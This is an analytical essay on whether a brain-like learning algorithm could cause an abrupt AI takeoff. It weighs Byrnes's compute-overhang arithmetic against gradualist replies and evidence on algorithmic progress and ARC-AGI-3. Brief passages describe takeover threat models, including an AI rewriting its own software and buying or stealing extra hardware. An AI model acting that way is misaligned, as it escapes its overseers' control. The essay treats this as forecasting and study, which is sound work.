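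| Training compute | RTX 4090, general arithmetic (8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s) | RTX 4090, matrices (3.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s) | Ten H100s (10^16 FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^22 FLOP (a thousandth of GPT-4) | 7.6 years | 23 months | 23 days |
| 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP (20 years at 10^14 FLOP/s) | 24 years | 6 years | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (lifetime anchor) | 380 years | 96 years | 3.2 years |

The top row is close to Byrnes's claim, provided the algorithm consists mostly of matrix multiplication. But at the 30% utilisation that real clusters achieve, the 23 days become 11 weeks. To finish twenty years of learning in two weeks at that utilisation, the algorithm would have to run on about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly a 17th of his upper bound. His reserve factor of 100 covers the difference, so his figures are consistent, but the two-week estimate then depends on that factor, the only number he does not justify.

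Cannell's view of memory would change the answer far more. His lowest figure for the memory traffic of a human lifetime is 10^23 bytes. Ten H100s can move about 3.35 × 10^13 bytes a second, so they would need 95 years to move that much data.

Speed is a separate requirement, because squeezing twenty years of learning into two weeks means learning about 500 times as fast as a person. Byrnes assumes a speedup of "100+", which he expects to come from faster chips, learning from many experiences in parallel and cutting out the time that people waste. He had pointed out in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that silicon switches about ten million times faster than neurons, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at splitting up the work and still finish it a hundred times faster. He also thinks a machine could learn from videos, books and virtual environments, which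 can run at any speed, and practise in a real robot body only at the end.

If Byrnes is right, training would cost very little. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* priced 3 × 10^23 FLOP at about $200,000 in 2025, and at that rate 2 × 10^22 FLOP costs about $13,000. In 2021 Byrnes had argued only that the cost would plausibly be below $10 million. At 10^14 FLOP/s per copy, the 15 million H100 equivalents that existed in January 2026 could also run 150 million copies at full speed, in line with his expectation that there will be enough hardware for hundreds of millions.

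### Cotra's factor of a thousand

Cotra's penalty on the lifetime anchor is a factor of a thousand, the same as Byrnes's saving over GPT-4. Applying that penalty to his algorithm would raise its compute requirement to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the amount used to train GPT-4.

He has two answers to the penalty besides the calculator analogy. He rejects Cotra's expectation that a larger model will need more data to train, because she drew it from deep neural networks and he is imagining a different kind of algorithm. He also illustrates the double-counting charge with electricity. On the hardware figures he used in 2021, a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s draws 200 kilowatts. A brain uses 20 watts, so the computer is already 10,000 times worse. Multiplying by another thousand because human artefacts are generally wasteful would give 200 megawatts for one brain, which nobody would believe. (An H100 now does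 that much arithmetic on about 700 watts, but the logic is unaffected.)

He illustrates how the factor could fall below 1 with a small circuit of perhaps thirty neurons that passes a wave of activity around in a loop, as circuits that control rhythmic movements do. A program could simulate all thirty cells and their connections, or it could replace them with one line that computes a sine wave. No one knows how much of the brain can be simplified like this, and a circuit that produces a regular rhythm is about the easiest case.

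The 2021 post left out Cotra's argument that evolution gives babies a head start. Byrnes addresses it in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where he describes the view that a brain is like a program that has already trained on millions of lifetimes. He mostly rejects this view. He thinks evolution did tune the brain's architecture and settings, but no more than a small team could work out by trial and error. He gives his reasons in a separate series of posts on brain-like AI. His reply is stronger if the cortex starts out random and uniform, so it rests on the same neuroscience as his case for a simple core.

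### Thirty person-years of research

Even if training takes little compute, the jump would not be abrupt if researchers spent decades perfecting the method in public. Byrnes's argument therefore also depends on his claim that very little research separates a method that looks irrelevant from superintelligence. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years. By his account, the scenario forecast *AI 2027* envisions millions of person-years for the same gap.

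Byrnes measures the time to superintelligence from the point when the new method is visibly on the way to human-level AI, either because people use it for intellectual work that language models cannot do or because many of them believe it will soon get there. He accepts that reaching this point could be hard and slow. Language models make it harder, since a new method will attract little money or attention until it can do something they cannot. Each improvement in language models therefore moves this point closer to superintelligence and shortens the period that outsiders would see.

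Byrnes expects the remaining gap to be small mainly because he thinks language models and brains become capable in different ways. A language model learns mostly by imitation. When the next letter in a text is "a", the model becomes more likely to write "a" in the same place. Byrnes calls this a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and says nothing in the brain resembles it. For example, a person who hears a baffling remark says "huh?" instead of starting to repeat it.

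To show how much imitation contributes, he imagines asking a model for a difficult proof. A model with random weights would produce it with a probability of 10^-50, and training it to imitate human text would raise that to 0.1%. Training on human ratings might then bring it to 1%, and practice on problems with checkable answers to 30%. In this made-up example, imitation accounts for 47 of the roughly 50 orders of magnitude of improvement. Imitation makes a model useful quickly, but he expects its gains to stop at about the limit of what people already know.

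A brain-like learner has no such shortcut. As evidence that people do not need one, Byrnes cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without a grammatical language to copy. A language model trained on no grammatical text would never create one. He compares the brain-like learner to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi and improved by playing against itself. Making such a program as good as a skilled human is hard, but making it far better than that takes little more than extra training. Between the fifteenth and fortieth hours of one training run, an earlier version that played only Go went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to surpassing the best.

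Byrnes argues that the same holds for general ability. Any obstacle he can think of that would stop a brain-like learner short of superintelligence would also stop it from using language and doing original work, so a learner that can do both has already overcome them all. He also doesn't think the system would need further research for each new job. People can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in a few hours without anyone redesigning their brains, and he expects the same of this AI.

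One weakness of the analogy is that a game of Go ends with a definite result and a program can play millions of games against itself, while a learner in medicine or business gets slower and noisier feedback. The contrast with imitation is also less sharp than when he wrote. Language models have since produced new results in mathematics, so the limit looks higher or less strict than he expected.

Sceptics also point to the history of language models, which seem to have become steadily more efficient through many small improvements over many years. If a new paradigm improved in the same way, it would take years to mature. Byrnes disputes this reading in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency only about tenfold since 2018, not counting the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language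 models.

Byrnes checks his view against nanochat, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, against about $43,000 for GPT-2, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes did not measure where the saving came from, but he suggests it could plausibly break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better training text, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software tuning.

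He then gives two reasons why a brain-like method would improve faster. Its abilities would not come from its training text, so it would not need the slow work of improving that text. And if a full training run is cheap, researchers can try ideas much more quickly. By his own numbers, though, learning algorithms and tuning still made GPT-2's successor about twelve times cheaper over seven years. A new method would presumably also start out unrefined, and his critics disagree with him mainly about how long refining it would take.

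### From irrelevant to superintelligent in two years or less

Byrnes estimates that 0 to 2 years would pass between the time the new method seems irrelevant and the arrival of superintelligence. At the low end, a single training run would take the system from seeming irrelevance to superintelligence, perhaps within a week. He compares the result to a million sped-up copies of von Neumann who can share thoughts directly. They might never have heard of cryptocurrency, but after a day of reading and experimenting they would understand it better than any expert.

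In 2021 he seemed to expect a slower transition. He wrote that optimised, industrial-scale training might plausibly follow within ten years of somebody understanding the brain's algorithm, and he guessed that building the software tools and training a workforce would take three to six of those years. The two forecasts can both be right because they start at different times. In the newer one, most of that engineering would happen while the method still looks like a research curiosity.

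He does not expect the world to get much experience with weaker versions either. A developer whose training runs cost almost nothing has no need to sell an early product to pay for the next one, and its engineers would do better to spend their time improving the system than releasing it. He thinks even internal use might not go far beyond testing. A careful developer could deliberately go slowly, but only if it were well ahead of everyone else and kept the algorithm secret, and he thinks that would give it a few extra months at most.

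Byrnes reaches this conclusion without assuming that AI improves itself. He uses Bostrom's model, in which the speed of improvement is effort divided by difficulty. Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff from language models assume that improvement is hard and getting harder, but that AIs doing research increase the effort even faster. Byrnes instead assumes that improvement is easy over this stretch, so ordinary human effort is enough. An AI that can do excellent AI research would appear along the way and might shorten the process a little. He argues that by then it would also be good at everything else, and the part that people disagree about would be over.

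### Two related predictions

The better-known argument for foom does depend on self-improvement. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much additional intelligence an AI gets for each unit it invests in improving itself. He introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones. The reaction rate doubled every two minutes, slowly enough to control, because the reaction depended on a few neutrons that arrived late. If the reactor had reached the same ratio without those late neutrons, the rate would have doubled every tenth of a second.

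Yudkowsky argues that an AI could be like the faster pile if it can reinvest its gains without waiting for new chip factories. It could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal access to far more hardware than it started with, and in a compute overhang that hardware would already be available. Human evolution suggests to him that gains in intelligence do not become exponentially harder to find, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

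Yudkowsky has made even bolder claims than Byrnes about hardware. According to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he once said that a superintelligence could probably fit a human-equivalent mind onto a 286 chip from 1982, and that he would not be surprised if human engineers could eventually do it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim and doubts the first, because a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory.

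The other prediction is *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a 2021 forum post. Its author expects the brain's learning algorithm to be radically different from today's neural networks and to fit into a handful of papers about as long and complex as Einstein's 1905 papers. The author predicts that it will take less than ten years to run the algorithm at scale once the mathematics is public, and that within ten more a start-up will be able to afford a version that surpasses the smartest person alive. This jump would take up to twenty years, much longer than the one Byrnes describes.

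The post adds little independent support, because its author names Byrnes's 2021 post as one of two things that prompted it and deliberately leaves out some of the technical reasoning. When readers asked how confident the author was, the author answered "at least 10%". One commenter gave a 60% chance that the brain uses a radically different algorithm and a 75% chance that a few papers could describe it. The commenter gave well under a 5% chance of running it at scale within ten years, arguing that a synapse-rich brain has far more connections than a chip with a similar number of transistors.

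## The case that efficiency arrives step by step

Byrnes's critics mostly grant that a much more efficient learning method may exist, but they doubt that it would go from obscurity to full strength in two years or less. They expect weak versions to come first, and developers to notice, sell and improve them. By the time the full-strength algorithm existed, its predecessors would already be using much of the spare compute, and people would have had some time to get used to them.

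### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, is the best-known defender of this view. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he took over the role from the economist Robin Hanson and revived and extended some of Hanson's arguments in a 2018 essay on the speed of takeoff. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

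Christiano claims that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the economy. His argument is partly financial. If a developer can raise enough to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier half that sum would have paid for an AI that could merely transform it, and the owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Someone would almost certainly have made that investment. Christiano therefore expects world output to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, but he expects it to last only a few years.

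Human evolution looks like a counterexample. People and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only people build spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, which chimpanzees manage reasonably well, and not for technology. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should pick up each useful ability as soon as it becomes available. Yudkowsky answers that the comparison is still evidence about which designs are possible. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change to a chimpanzee-like brain opened up an enormous range of abilities, and engineers could come across a change like that too.

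Yudkowsky also argues that a predecessor can have most of the ideas without having a good share of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the pile was almost self-sustaining but produced no useful power. He knows of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. Regulation could also keep weaker AI systems out of much of the economy until stronger ones arrive.

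Steady improvement can also have a sudden effect on work that people have to check. A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's 2025 post pointed out that as an AI gets better at such work, the cost of a finished job falls towards the cost of checking it and stays there until the AI is reliable enough that nobody needs to check. The labour cost then drops to almost nothing.

These replies show that gradual progress in design may not look gradual to outsiders. A reactor has a threshold because of the physics of a chain reaction, and the replies don't show that a learning algorithm has a similar one.

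Christiano's view also implies that developers would probably have found a hugely profitable method already. Byrnes had answered this by citing the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved. Mathematicians proved it with AI in November 2026, after 167 years, once companies were spending heavily on AI that could do mathematics. That is roughly what Byrnes's opponents would have predicted.

### Why cheap gains from hardware are seldom left unused

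AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the history of other technologies. It measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. Chess programs, for example, made a jump worth a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare on measures people care about, and AI Impacts had verified only around five such jumps. It then considers reasons AI might be an exception and finds none of them convincing, although it treats the question as open.

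One of those reasons concerns brain size. If people outdo other apes mainly because they have bigger brains, adding hardware to an AI might bring outsized gains. AI Impacts replies that developers would then be using huge amounts of hardware long before they reached human level, because they would not leave a cheap improvement unused. As this reply predicts, the industry has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on larger clusters because larger training runs kept producing better results.

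But AI Impacts allows an exception. Developers could not have used the extra hardware earlier if the chance to profit from it appeared suddenly, for instance because somebody found a single algorithm behind intelligence. A compute overhang after a breakthrough is such a case, so the argument that developers would already have taken any available gains can't rule it out. The disagreement is about whether the algorithm would be discovered all at once.

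AI Impacts doubts that a simple learning algorithm would cause a large jump. People have invented plenty of simple and valuable things, but large jumps are rare, so simplicity is not much of a reason to expect one. The strength of this argument depends on how many past inventions were as simple and as valuable as a general learning algorithm, and AI Impacts had not finished its survey of past jumps.

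The case for gradual progress is stronger against the claim that thousands of instant copies would cause a jump. A company that writes a slightly better audio player can put it on millions of computers overnight, but each copy replaces a player that was nearly as good. Copying enlarges a jump that has already happened. By this logic, the 1.5 million human-speed workers that Colossus 2 might run would matter less if language models were already doing similar work on the same chips.

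### Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Byrnes's 2025 post in detail. He expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. He says this estimate does not depend much on whether language models reach human level, because he would expect a new paradigm to arrive in stages too.

He doubts that a simple core would be quick to develop. The essentials of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but getting from the first language models to today's still took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is far more complicated than a language model.

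The first working versions would probably need a great deal of compute. Greenblatt predicts that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much larger cluster will train a system that automates big parts of AI research. If the first useful version needs a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime, or 10^27 FLOP by the central estimate, Colossus 2 could supply that in about 26 days at 30% use. Huge clusters therefore make an inefficient prototype worth running, which brings the new method into use sooner. The prototype also uses up most of the compute that would otherwise have been spare when the finished algorithm arrived. Each later gain in efficiency frees some compute, so how abrupt the change is depends on how quickly those gains follow.

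Byrnes says a brain-like learner would have no shortcut to human ability because it does not copy human text. Greenblatt replies that developers could give it one by running a brain-like algorithm with 10^26 FLOP of imitation learning on the best available text, or by combining it with an existing language model. He argues that the result would be useful earlier, at a lower level of ability, and would fit the existing trend.

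Byrnes thinks the mixture would do harm. He imagines a brain module that makes a person repeat whatever she has heard others say in the same situation, and he expects it to get in the way of understanding. He agrees that predicting what someone else would say, without repeating it, does help. Greenblatt objects that language models do more than repeat. Training on random computer code, for instance, makes them better at other things. Byrnes also says that a mixture no better than a language model would not affect his forecast, which counts time only from when a system does something language models can't. That is consistent, but it narrows his forecast, leaving room for years of mixed systems that are about as good as language models and from which people learn a lot about the new method.

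Greenblatt and Byrnes also read the history of Go differently. Byrnes had argued from AlphaZero that getting from skilled to far superhuman play takes very little extra work. Greenblatt cites the 25 hours in which one Go program climbed past the best human players, but he notes that Go and chess programs as a whole took years to cross the range of human ability. He measures progress in standard deviations of human skill, where two above the median is a skilled player and 7.5 is far beyond any human. He estimates that in Go, ten times as much compute raised a program's skill by two to four standard deviations, so going from skilled to far superhuman would take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute.

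He also warns that progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, partly because a developer who wanted only the weaker level would have chosen a different model size. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top humans. If that rate held over the whole distance, the increase would be about 40,000-fold. The lower estimates would fit within the 3,800 lifetimes that Colossus 2 can run in 100 days, but the highest would not.

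Byrnes prefers to compare language models to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's, and the new paradigm to DeepMind's. Greenblatt points out that, on this comparison, language models would already be doing a substantial share of human work when the new method overtook the best humans, which would probably take a year or two and vast amounts of compute. That would be a sharp change, but very different from a small group surprising the world with a few chips.

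### Looking for a bottleneck

Byrnes mainly responds to these arguments by challenging others to name an obstacle that would slow progress enough to make it smooth. The obstacle would have to let the new method do impressive things that are clearly on the way to human-level AI, yet still block superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. He says he can't think of one, but Greenblatt and others suggested several.

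Greenblatt's own candidate is compute efficiency. Researchers might have an algorithm that matches top experts but needs a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime, and then spend years closing the gap. Such a system would be extremely impressive, which satisfies the first half of the challenge. Byrnes thinks the gap would close quickly because, once people understood the brain's method in outline, they could look up the details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. He also expects training to take so little compute that researchers could test ideas rapidly.

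Training would take little compute only once the algorithm was finished. While a run still takes 10^27 FLOP, even the owner of the largest data centre could do only about one a month, so researchers would have to test most ideas on small versions and hope that the results carried over to full-size runs. Neuroscience papers might help, but researchers have had them for years and still can't say what the layers of the cortex do.

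Another commenter proposed that the brain's algorithm might consist of, say, twenty innovations. Evolution works by small changes that must each be useful, so it could hardly have produced a mechanism that does nothing until the last part is in place. Researchers who had found some of the twenty might have a very expensive human-level AI, or one about as capable as an unskilled worker, and would still have to find the rest.

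There are two good replies to the argument from evolution. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in, even though its inventors improved it gradually. And rats may already have all the important innovations. If so, evolution still had to supply a larger brain with blood and protect it from cancer, while an engineer would only have to change a number and buy more chips. So the order in which evolution found the parts tells us little about the order in which researchers will, and we don't know how many parts there are.

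Engineering seems too brief a bottleneck to make efficiency arrive step by step. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes estimates that adapting software to a particular set of chips can make a hasty first version perhaps 20 times faster, and that a threefold speedup may still be left to find many months later. These gains are limited because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. An algorithm that has to process its experiences one at a time would be harder to speed up, since memory traffic could slow it down on any cluster.

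One of Byrnes's critics suggested that the way people learn from each other might slow down near human level, for some of the same reasons that imitation does. If so, a machine that learned quickly from textbooks and teachers would stay near the level of good experts until it had done its own research, which would be much slower. Byrnes's comparison with Go doesn't cover this possibility, because a Go program can produce its own experience as fast as its chips allow.

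Compute efficiency meets the challenge best. Poor compute efficiency could take months or many years to fix, depending on how many separate improvements lie between a first version and a good one. The history of machine learning offers some evidence on that.

### How algorithms have improved so far

Two estimates make improvement look fast and steady. Epoch AI once estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance had halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better methods make the same compute about four times as effective each year. He said companies regularly find small improvements of around 1.2 times, sometimes find one of about 2 times, and once in a while find one of 10 times.

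Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested where the gains came from. They trained language models with older and newer methods and compared the compute each needed. The measure is

gain = FLOP the old method needs ÷ FLOP the new method needs,

for the same accuracy at predicting text. Most of the gain came from two changes. One was the replacement of LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text one word at a time, by the Transformer in 2017. The other was the Chinchilla correction of 2022. Until then, developers had followed a rule that made their models too large and trained them on too little text. They had missed the mistake for years, partly because it cost little until training runs became enormous, and partly because finding it meant doing many expensive runs.

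Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reviews these results alongside other estimates. The table gives the main ones.

| Change | Gain in smaller runs | Gain in larger runs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 6 times at 10^15 FLOP | 91 times at the scale of 2017's large runs (extrapolated) |
| Chinchilla correction | None at 10^20 FLOP | 10 times or more in the largest runs |
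| Mixture of experts (each word uses only part of the network) | 2 times, in Gundlach's estimate | 7 times at 10^22 FLOP or 20 times at 10^20, in two other studies |
| Small refinements to the Transformer | 1.3 times altogether | Little different |

The refinements in the last row overlapped, so their combined gain was less than the 3.5 times they would have given if their separate gains had multiplied. Byrnes draws on results like these to estimate a gain of less than tenfold since 2018, excluding the Transformer and Chinchilla. He multiplies 3 for mixture of experts, 1.5 for the refinements and 2 for tricks that Gundlach's group did not test, which gives 9.

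Commenters thought this was too low. One listed more than a dozen methods from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot that the experiments had not covered, including Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters that the commenter credited with a factor of 2 on its own. Gundlach replied that his group had deliberately covered only the period up to mid-2023. The commenter also pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, needed only about a tenth of the compute to match two families of 2023 models on a common-sense test. Byrnes answered that DeepMind had trained Gopher on twenty times as many books. Public information doesn't show which explanation is right.

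Byrnes finds Amodei's figure harder to explain, because it would imply a thousands-fold improvement in seven years. He suspects double counting. When a company doubles its cluster, its chips spend more time waiting for each other, and engineers work hard to restore the old level of utilization. If the company counts that work as an algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips, it has counted one improvement twice. Published figures fit this suspicion, since large training runs from 2019 to 2025 used between 30% and 55% of their chips' rated speed, with no clear rise. However, Amodei knows far more about the subject than Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model.

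Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who worked on the eight-month estimate, accepts much of Gundlach's argument but sees a serious weakness in the experiments. They went up to only 10^18 FLOP, and to under 10^17 for LSTMs, so applying the results to modern runs of 10^23 FLOP means extrapolating across at least five orders of magnitude. He thinks a large part of progress comes from better training data, including distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Ho guesses that software has improved about tenfold a year overall, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times.

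Byrnes's nanochat example fits this view, because better training text is the largest factor in his breakdown of the saving over GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users linked to, whereas nanochat learned from carefully selected educational material. That material probably helped on the tests, which measured knowledge and reasoning. Byrnes attributes a factor of 5 to learning algorithms, which is an improvement of only 26% a year.

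Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is the most recent large change, and there is no agreed estimate of its size in FLOP. A model tries a mathematics or programming problem many times, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models showed what the method could do in late 2024, and it spread through the industry in 2025. Forethought thinks it has probably produced the largest single leap in AI performance of the past few years. It worked because developers applied it to language models that had already learned from human text, the sort of mixture Greenblatt expects. But it also has something like a threshold, because training has nothing to strengthen if a model never gets a problem right. The method therefore does little for weak models.

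This record doesn't settle the argument between Byrnes and his critics. A few ideas seem to account for most of the progress in the core algorithm, so one more could matter a great deal. Byrnes also concludes that researchers quickly get close to the best that a given approach can do, and would do so again with a new one. Christiano is sympathetic to that conclusion. He wrote in 2018 that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given modern computers, data and software tools, might nearly catch up with the AI of 2017 in three years. He and Byrnes disagree mainly about whether a very different approach remains to be found. In the critics' favor, none of these changes took a method from irrelevance to dominance in one training run, and each improved systems that people were already using.

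### Gains that grow with compute

Forethought calls an algorithm scale-dependent if its advantage over the older method changes with the size of the training run. The Transformer is the clearest example. Ho reports that its advantage over an LSTM grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. A scale-independent algorithm that is 2 times better in a tiny experiment is also 2 times better in the largest run.

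Gundlach's group estimated that all the changes from 2017 to 2025 improved efficiency 21,400-fold for runs of the size developers had reached by 2025. For runs of 10^18 FLOP, the estimated gain was only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the Transformer. Much of the apparent progress from new ideas therefore came from the same few ideas producing larger gains as companies built bigger clusters.

Those gains took eight years to achieve because the hardware took eight years to build. If today's clusters had existed in 2017, developers could have achieved a large part of the gains as soon as they had learned to run a Transformer at full scale. Past progress was therefore smooth partly because chip-making was smooth, so it is weak evidence about what would happen if a scale-dependent algorithm arrived when the chips already existed. Forethought makes the same point about timing with a hypothetical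 algorithm that gives a gain of 3 if found today but might give a gain of 100 if found later, when runs are larger.

Large clusters also make such an algorithm harder to overlook. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a very poor version would now beat an LSTM by perhaps 100 times instead of 1,000, and researchers would notice immediately. This supports the gradualists, because a method that works very well at scale should attract attention while its early versions are still poor.

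A method's advantage might appear only in large runs, so researchers with a few chips could try it and conclude that it was useless. Chinchilla shows how long an efficiency gain can go unnoticed, even inside companies with plenty of hardware. A brain-like algorithm might likewise sit in obscure papers for years, then improve suddenly when somebody ran it on a large cluster.

The advantage could also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, in which developers remove poor text before training. Filtering helped small runs but hurt large ones, because with enough compute a model did better when trained on all the text. An algorithm that learns well from little experience might similarly have a smaller advantage when a developer has plenty of data and the compute to use it. Spare hardware would then add much less than its size suggests. Human learning doesn't show which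 way the advantage would go, because nobody has trained a brain on a thousand lifetimes of experience.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Language models have meanwhile become much better at learning from a few trials. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a test that measures this directly. An AI system plays small games it has never seen, on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. It has to work out the rules and the goal by pressing keys and clicking. Each game has at least six levels that build on one another. The games use no words or numbers, and people can finish most of them within a few minutes.

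The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people. An action is anything that changes the game. Thinking time does not count, so the test measures sample efficiency, not compute efficiency. In March 2026 people could solve every game, and the best AI systems scored under 1%.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's models |
|---|---|---|---|
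| March | Best systems | Under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize published the September figures in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the higher November figures in *Results*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported the standard November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

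The standard setup, which is the same for every company, lets a model carry written notes from one move to the next but discards the rest of its reasoning after each action. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning and condenses long games into summaries. OpenAI objected to the standard setup in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, published after the July result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that it is fair to use general settings available to every customer, but not software built for the test.

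The setup makes a surprisingly large difference to the score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup with its reasoning switched off, and 62.7% in the standard one with reasoning at its highest. News reports had compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. Compared fairly, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months, and from under 1% to 70–79% between March and November.

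GPT-6 Astra also learned faster than people did, at least as measured by the number of actions needed to finish each level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and used the median among those who finished each level as the human baseline. In the adapted setup, the model needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of the levels and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules, it plays about as efficiently as a person, although it had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

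Both sides can use this result. ARC Prize called the September model a "step-function change", and scores did rise abruptly, from almost nothing to more than half marks in six months. But the jump happened within the existing paradigm, in products that companies were selling, and there were visible steps on the way, such as Claude Opus 5's 30% in July. Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 97% six weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so no company stayed ahead for long. Smaller models are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, nine days after the larger Sonnet 5.5 scored 72%, which suggests that the ability appears quite suddenly as models become more capable.

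The games leave out most of what makes human learning useful. ARC Prize acknowledges that they are short and predictable and that each has a fixed goal. Players do not have to remember anything for months or deal with people, and no game tests whether a system could learn a profession from a few years of experience.

Earlier practice may also account for some of the improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models trained on enormous numbers of puzzles resembling its two previous tests, whether or not their developers intended it. While working on one of those tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's code for colours, which nobody had given it. A developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them until the real ones were mostly familiar. The designers of *ARC-AGI-3* tried to prevent this by making its hidden games unlike the public ones, but a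 model could still have practised on thousands of other invented games. It would then learn a new game quickly because of that practice, as an experienced player does, but it would have practised far more than any person has.

The test also provides little information about computation, because it does not penalize thinking. ARC Prize estimated that a human player's brain uses about 0.07 cents' worth of electricity per game. The 99.9% run cost $18,817.

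## Whether learning from less data takes more compute

GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer moves than people needed, but the run cost nearly $19,000 in computation. Samuel Knoche, who wrote a 2026 forum post on sample efficiency, thinks AI could learn from far less data than it does now, but that most ways of achieving this use more computation. If he is right, running an algorithm with human sample efficiency would take up most of a data centre, leaving little computing power spare.

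### The size of the gap

Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, gives the usual comparison of how much data people and models learn from. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words over the roughly 105,000 waking hours between birth and age eighteen. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, a difference he calls close to a million-fold. Twenty trillion tokens is 100,000 times the person's word count, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times.

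He makes a similar comparison for driving. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice, and even if all sixteen years of earlier experience count as training, Patel puts the self-driving companies three to four orders of magnitude behind. That holds for Tesla but probably not for Waymo. By Knoche's figures, Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its software and Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million without a driver. At 25 miles an hour those are 400 million hours and 8 million hours, or about 4,300 and 90 times a sixteen-year-old's waking life. (Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, and neither company need have used every real one.)

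The data that models need after pretraining is harder to explain away. For each new skill, AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write example answers and grading criteria, and the model then attempts each exercise hundreds or thousands of times. Patel points out that an educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language.

### Is the comparison fair?

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. The AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's eyes had received about 57 times as much data as the text used to train a large model. Knoche thinks that is too high. LeCun assumed that each fibre of the optic nerve carries 80 bits a second, but measurements on guinea pigs suggest about 10, and a child's two eyes see nearly the same scene. Training texts have also grown, to as much as 40 trillion tokens. After these corrections, a twelve-year-old's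 eyes have sent the brain about 2.4 × 10^15 bits, still about 15 times the information in the text.

Patel instead converts the same experience to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, about a thousandth of what the models train on. The disagreement is about how much of the raw signal is new information. Gwern (2024), a pseudonymous writer on AI, argues in the long essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that almost none of it is. Someone sitting in a room looking at a screen receives a huge number of bits that were already predictable from the previous second. Estimates of the information in an image are usually a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

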